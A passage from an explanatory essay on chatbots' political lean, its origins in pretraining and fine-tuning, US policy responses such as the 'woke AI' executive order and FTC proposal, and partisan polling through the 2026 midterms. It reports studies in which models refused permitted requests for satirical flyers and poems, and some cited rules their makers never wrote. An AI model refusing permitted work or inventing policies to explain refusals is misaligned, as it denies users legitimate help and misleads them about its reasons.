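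One of their examples closely resembles the complaints of 2023. GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

These low scores don't contradict OpenAI's estimate, because Phan and colleagues deliberately asked for one-sided praise and criticism, which few ordinary users do. Their scale also measures inconsistency but not which side benefits from it, and deciding that two subjects are true counterparts is a political judgement. The judge was again GPT-5.5, one of the models in the comparison, although the researchers found that other judges ranked the models in the same order. They also showed that developers can reduce the problem, by training a small open model from Alibaba on roughly a thousand prompts, which raised its score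 from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent.

### Counting refusals

The joke and poem screenshots of 2023 mostly lacked repetition and a fixed set of comparisons, but a study from July 2026 had both. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content moderation, asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical poems criticising leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places, including China and Saudi Arabia, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five, including Britain and the United States, do not. The researchers made each request five times and counted refusals automatically, and human judgement agreed with the automated count 97 per cent of the time.

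The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that the models refused an average of 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 per cent of requests about the others, though the rates differed widely between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
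| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 refused often, but at similar rates whether or not the target was a restrictive government, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused only when it was. Counting total refusals would have made GPT-5.2 look worse, even though only Llama treated restrictive governments differently.

The models' explanations were unreliable. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when asked for a flyer about Xi Jinping, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. This is a reason to distrust ChatGPT's explanations of its refusals in the 2023 screenshots, since a chatbot can cite a rule that its maker never wrote. The Board could not identify the cause of the gap, and its study doesn't compare American parties. But it is hard to see why American companies would want to protect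 the Saudi crown prince, so a large gap can probably arise without a political motive.

### Where the lean comes from

Rozado and Chau pointed to the pretraining text, the human raters and OpenAI's rules as possible causes of the lean. Fine-tuning on text from another chatbot could also cause it. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning should help separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of the other causes.

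In his 2024 study, Rozado gave the tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. They scored close to the political centre, which seems to suggest that the chatbots' lean comes from fine-tuning, but random answers do too. Base models also often fail to answer the question, and on average 42 per cent of their replies were unusable, compared with 11 per cent of the chatbots'. When Rozado checked a sample by hand, he agreed with the automatic reading of the base models' replies only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the chatbots. He called the result inconclusive, because a lean from pretraining could stay hidden until fine-tuning teaches the model to answer questions.

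*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, compared models' answers with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback matched the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people better than its base models did. That shift could have come from the raters' preferences or from the sample answers that OpenAI's trainers wrote.

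Newer studies can use open models, whose makers publish the training data and save a copy of the model at each stage of training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined one such model, OLMo 3. Most of its training text had no political lean, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining collection and by about 6.3 to 1 in the first set of fine-tuning examples. The researchers then tested the model at each stage on many rewordings of 239 policy statements from European voting guides. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished one, although its answers were weaker and less consistent.

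Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training text correlated with those in the model's answers at 0.91 or higher at every stage of training. This doesn't prove that the text caused the answers, and the evidence covers every stage for only one model. Still, it suggests that pretraining sets the direction of the lean and fine-tuning strengthens it. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in OLMo 3, using a different measure of bias. That measure rose from 17.8 per cent after pretraining to 35.8 per cent after the first round of fine-tuning and 51.5 per cent by the end.

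Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning plays a larger role. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that base models are often fairly neutral and fine-tuned models are further left on economic and cultural questions. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven pairs of base and fine-tuned models which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in a dispute. Six of the base models were nearly neutral. In six of the pairs, fine-tuning moved the model towards or away from China in line with its developer's home region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

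However, Bladon and Bent measured attitudes to countries, not left-right lean. They also used forced-choice questions, which they acknowledge may not reveal biases that a base model already has. The most likely reading of all this work is that both stages matter, in proportions that differ by subject and model.

Even if fine-tuning has a large effect, safety rules might not be the cause, because much fine-tuning has nothing to do with safety. For his 2024 study, Rozado fine-tuned a new version of RightWingGPT on nearly 32,000 passages from sources such as National Review and the economist Thomas Sowell. He made a left-wing counterpart and a moderate one in the same way, and each moved to its intended part of the political spectrum. Like the original RightWingGPT, these models show only what political fine-tuning can do, and Rozado warned against treating them as evidence that companies deliberately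 fine-tune their models for political ends.

He suggested that a lean could emerge by accident if models apply ordinary cultural norms from their training to political subjects. For instance, teaching a chatbot to speak considerately about minorities might also shift its answers on immigration. Content safety could then contribute to the lean. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. The clearest effect of OpenAI's written rules in the data is towards neutrality. GPT-4 declined to take sides on most of the Political Compass, and testers found a lean by getting around that reluctance.

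Grok is also some evidence against the theory that company policy produces the lean. Musk has campaigned against "woke" AI, yet people of both parties rated his company's models as left-leaning. Similar pretraining text is a simpler explanation. Rozado suggested that developers may also have copied ChatGPT's politics by fine-tuning their models on its output, but he doubted that this could account for all 24 chatbots.

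To test Chau's claim directly, researchers could fine-tune two copies of the same base model on the same examples, but leave out the examples about harmful or hateful content for one copy. If the copy trained with those examples leaned further left, the safety training would be the cause. None of these studies ran that experiment, but researchers could run it with OLMo 3 because its fine-tuning data is public.

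## Has AI safety become a partisan issue?

Even if safety training has little to do with chatbots' political lean, a belief that it does could turn conservatives against AI safety in general. A writer on an online forum for effective altruists gave an early version of this warning. The post seems to predate ChatGPT, since its examples are GPT-3 and image generators such as DALL-E. The writer argued that companies blocked offensive images mainly to protect themselves from liability, and that calling this "safety" discredited people who were trying to prevent a catastrophe. The writer called these restrictions "safety theater", and thought that companies should admit when they were avoiding lawsuits and that everyone should use different words for reducing bias and preventing extinction.

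Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist and a conservative who worries about AI causing human extinction, put the warning in partisan terms in the comments. He thought that tens of millions of centrists, conservatives and libertarians saw technology companies' content rules as left-wing censorship and would assume that AI safety researchers were working out how to automate it.

The post's author replied that filters also annoy people on the left, for example by blocking sex education or queer topics, and Miller largely agreed. Another commenter thought content filters had little to do with the problem. The quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics, a field more concerned with bias and discrimination, was already old, and ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru criticised AI safety to much larger audiences. The post's main evidence of public confusion was a handful of tweets its author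 found by searching for "AI safety" and "AI ethics".

If Miller was right, the complaint about biased chatbots should have spread to safety work on catastrophic risks, and Republicans should now be clearly more hostile to that work than Democrats are.

### From complaint to federal policy

The complaint reached the government in 2025. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes how Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, subpoenaed 16 technology companies in March to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products. That summer Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened four companies with a deceptive-practices claim because their chatbots had allegedly placed Donald Trump last when ranking five presidents on antisemitism. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer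 that a state cannot use the threat of a consumer protection case to change how a chatbot ranks the president.

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts and to be ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Because this rule covers only intentional encoding, a political lean that a model picks up from its pretraining text might not break it, although the model could still fall short of the order's general demand for neutrality.

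In White House budget office memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Russell Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and every new contract for a language model must include the two principles. Sellers must provide their acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and its known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of political bias tests, and the types of output that its safety filters restrict. They can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages compliance, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

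These requirements are fairly mild. Vought told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, and most large developers already publish much of the basic documentation. The memo treats content safety as a possible source of bias, but it sets no rules on catastrophic risk.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed going much further. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply to AI products sold to anyone. According to *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FTC reasons that users expect a chatbot to aim for accurate answers, so a company that secretly trains it to pursue an ideological goal is deceiving them. Honest mistakes caused by the technology's limits wouldn't count as deception.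 A company could also avoid liability by telling users about its aims, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

The administration's case resembles Rozado's original complaint that ChatGPT claimed to be neutral while taking sides. The administration also objects to Colorado's AI law, which concerns discrimination, for instance in hiring or lending. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argued that the law appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideological objectives, and that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked businesses and consumers for their experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

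Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign for free expression, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argued that a developer can't build a useful chatbot without choosing which answers to prefer, so there is no unaltered version for the FTC to restore. They quoted a 2026 paper by Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who point out that even a representative group of raters would pass on their society's prevailing views. The groups also compared the proposal to an agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer. They accepted that the government may choose what it buys, so the July 2025 order may well be lawful.

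The groups' best evidence that the proposal favors one side is its choice of examples. The FTC warns about developers who train a model to correct "historical injustices" or to promote "equity", both progressive aims. The groups also observed that a later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate change or vaccines. The free-market R Street Institute shares the administration's dislike of state AI laws, but its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. Requiring companies to be open about their aims is reasonable, but someone has to decide which answers are distorted, and here that would be an agency whose chairman wants the policy to advance the president's goals.

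Both FTC commissioners voted for the proposed statement, and the agency took comments until 31 July 2026. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal with no effective date, and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final version would have limited force, because a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can issue, as the law firm BCLP (2026) pointed out.

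### The dispute over Humans First

The order, the memo and the FTC proposal all concern what chatbots say. In 2026 the complaint extended to work on catastrophic risk, when David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", attacked Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Sacks shared an article in which Jordan Schachtel, publisher of the website The Dossier, accused effective altruists of infiltrating the right. Miller reported on the effective altruists' forum that Sacks had called the group a "censorship power play".

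Those words are probably Schachtel's, from *Astroturf and EA Dollars* in The Dossier, where he described the effective altruists' whole policy agenda as censorship "dressed up in safety language". Miller gave a different title for the article that Sacks shared, so it may have been another version or a separate piece on the same theme. Either way, a senior official was promoting the idea that people who campaign against catastrophic risks are really trying to control speech, which is the confusion Miller had predicted.

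Miller was also under attack as a member of Humans First. He replied that he was both an effective altruist and a conservative, that the article misrepresented the campaign, and that effective altruists should fight back harder when senior officials smeared them.

Schachtel was largely right about the group's origins. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Humans First grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety. Its early funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who belongs to the effective altruism movement. The group first tried to unite left and right. The speakers and organisers at a meeting in a New York church hall in March included Joe Allen, an associate of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Jeremy Ornstein, known for his work in the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement.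 A month later the group relaunched as "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise Trump's rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer told the Examiner that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz and had separated from the Center before she joined.

Schachtel had much less evidence that the aim was censorship. He wrote that the movement wanted "content governance standards" but cited no proposal to restrict what chatbots say about politics. In May, Humans First published a letter in which more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, asked Trump to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. A government could abuse that power to influence a model's politics, as Chau's manifesto had warned it could with licensing. But the signatories wanted Trump to have the power, so they are unlikely to be part of a left-wing plot to silence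 conservatives.

Kremer even used the grievance about censorship to argue for regulation. She said that "the same Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" now wanted to develop dangerous AI without restraint. A conservative who distrusts OpenAI because of its content rules could easily conclude that the government should watch it more closely. The forum post and Miller had discussed only the opposite reaction.

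### What voters want, and whom they trust

Sacks and Schachtel's view of AI safety could be unusual among Republicans, so polls are a better test of whether the issue is partisan. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found, in a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, that majorities of both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the Democratic majority was much larger. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found almost no difference between the parties on several specific safety measures in a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of likely voters in September, included questions about both safety and the president.

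| Position | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute | 88% | 83% |
| Safety tests before release should be mandatory | AI Policy Institute | 72% | 72% |
| The government should test top models for national security risks | AI Policy Institute | 56% | 65% |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% |
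| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI* | 4% | 40% |
| Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 73% | 8% |

The parties barely differ on safety measures but differ widely on Trump. *Trump and AI* found a 7-point gap on safety and a 36-point gap on the president's policy in the same sample. The gap on Annenberg's question about regulation falls in between, probably because the question asks people to judge the government. With Trump in office, a Republican who says the government has done too little is also criticising a Republican administration.

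The AI Policy Institute favours regulation, and the wording of its poll probably raised support for it. Few people would oppose an off switch for a powerful machine, and questions that ask people to agree or disagree tend to attract agreement. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight versions of the question. The wording also affected which party was more supportive. Republicans were ahead when a question mentioned national security or America's adversaries, and Democrats were ahead when it mentioned government-led standards or international coordination. The poll used volunteers from online panels and included only about 339 Republicans, so a five-point gap could be chance. Easy wording should raise support in both parties, but it would explain their agreement only if one of them were close to its ceiling, and at 72 per cent neither was.

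Party loyalty is also weaker on AI than on most subjects. Annenberg asked about eight policy areas, and the 65-point gap over Harris and Trump on AI was the smallest. The gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. In *Trump and AI*, 77 per cent of Republicans approved of the president's performance overall, but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy and 42 per cent weren't sure about it.

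The most recent of these national polls fits the same pattern. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 8 in 10 Americans want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. The Associated Press story on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), reports that 64 per cent thought AI was moving too fast and that people in both parties were concerned. Few people thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, although 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's performance on it.

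### The wrong party dislikes OpenAI

Republicans rate OpenAI more highly than Democrats do, which suggests that "woke" ChatGPT did not leave them with a lasting grievance against the company. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual survey of company reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The partisan gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, but it was only 1 point for Anthropic, which has had a public dispute with the Trump administration. John Gerzema, who runs the polling company, said that big technology firms had seemed more left-wing for a decade but that the AI companies other than Anthropic had "all shifted to the right".

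The 2024 score is more telling because it came a year after the argument over jokes and poems, and in the year of the Gemini pictures, when any grievance should have been fresh. Republicans still rated OpenAI's answers as slanted to the left in the study by Westwood and colleagues, but most of them apparently don't hold it against the company very much. However, a reputation score covers far more than politics, and some Republicans may have warmed to OpenAI because it has tried to make ChatGPT more neutral.

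The biggest change between 2024 and 2026 was the president. Trump has embraced the AI industry, which Axios suggests may have reassured some of his supporters. It may also have put off Democrats. Worry about jobs is another likely cause. In Annenberg's survey, 50 per cent of employed Democrats feared losing work to AI, compared with 32 per cent of employed Republicans. Axios also points to young people, who lean left and are especially worried about entry-level jobs. Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, are unpopular too. Annenberg found that 49 per cent of Americans opposed new ones in their area and 21 per cent supported them.

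These causes have little to do with chatbots' politics. They also push Democrats away from the industry, whereas Chau and Miller had described a problem among conservatives.

### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that it hadn't decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. An NBC exit poll seems to support the second view, since 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters can call many things a major factor. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026),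 in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, offered the sensible compromise that AI touched on issues that did influence votes, such as the economy and corruption.

The campaign money didn't divide neatly by party. In *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, Gage (2026) counted $72.3 million of spending by political groups focused on AI. About $27.9 million came from groups aligned with the industry and $44.4 million from groups that wanted more safety rules or were hostile to the big AI companies. The main industry network, Leading the Future, had one arm for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans. Its largest donors included Marc Andreessen, who had warned that AI was inheriting social media's censorship, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which critics had accused of such censorship. The two men agreed about regulation, whatever their views on ChatGPT's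 political bias.

Voters opposed the industry in both conservative and liberal places. Gage reports that the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states. Two months earlier, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) had described the left-wing senator and Bannon as unlikely allies in the backlash against AI. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* observes that Trump's attempt to override state AI laws has caused more confusion, because it challenges voters in states as different as California and South Dakota. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 20 per cent of Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

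Politicians in both parties are now competing to lead on AI safety. In December, the Democratic congresswoman Trahan argued on the news site Transformer that voters had backed limits on AI and that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan, 2026). The Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran wrote a companion piece on how his party could help America "win the AI race safely". Trahan had also worked with the Republican Jay Obernolte on a bill to regulate the most advanced models.

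Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stronger law, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. With their large majorities, the Democrats have less need to compromise and could pass it with few Republican votes. That might divide the public more than ChatGPT's jokes did, because the parties move far apart once a question mentions a politician. But Trump would have to sign the law unless Congress overrode his veto, and Republican voters would find it harder to dismiss a law he signed as a Democratic project.
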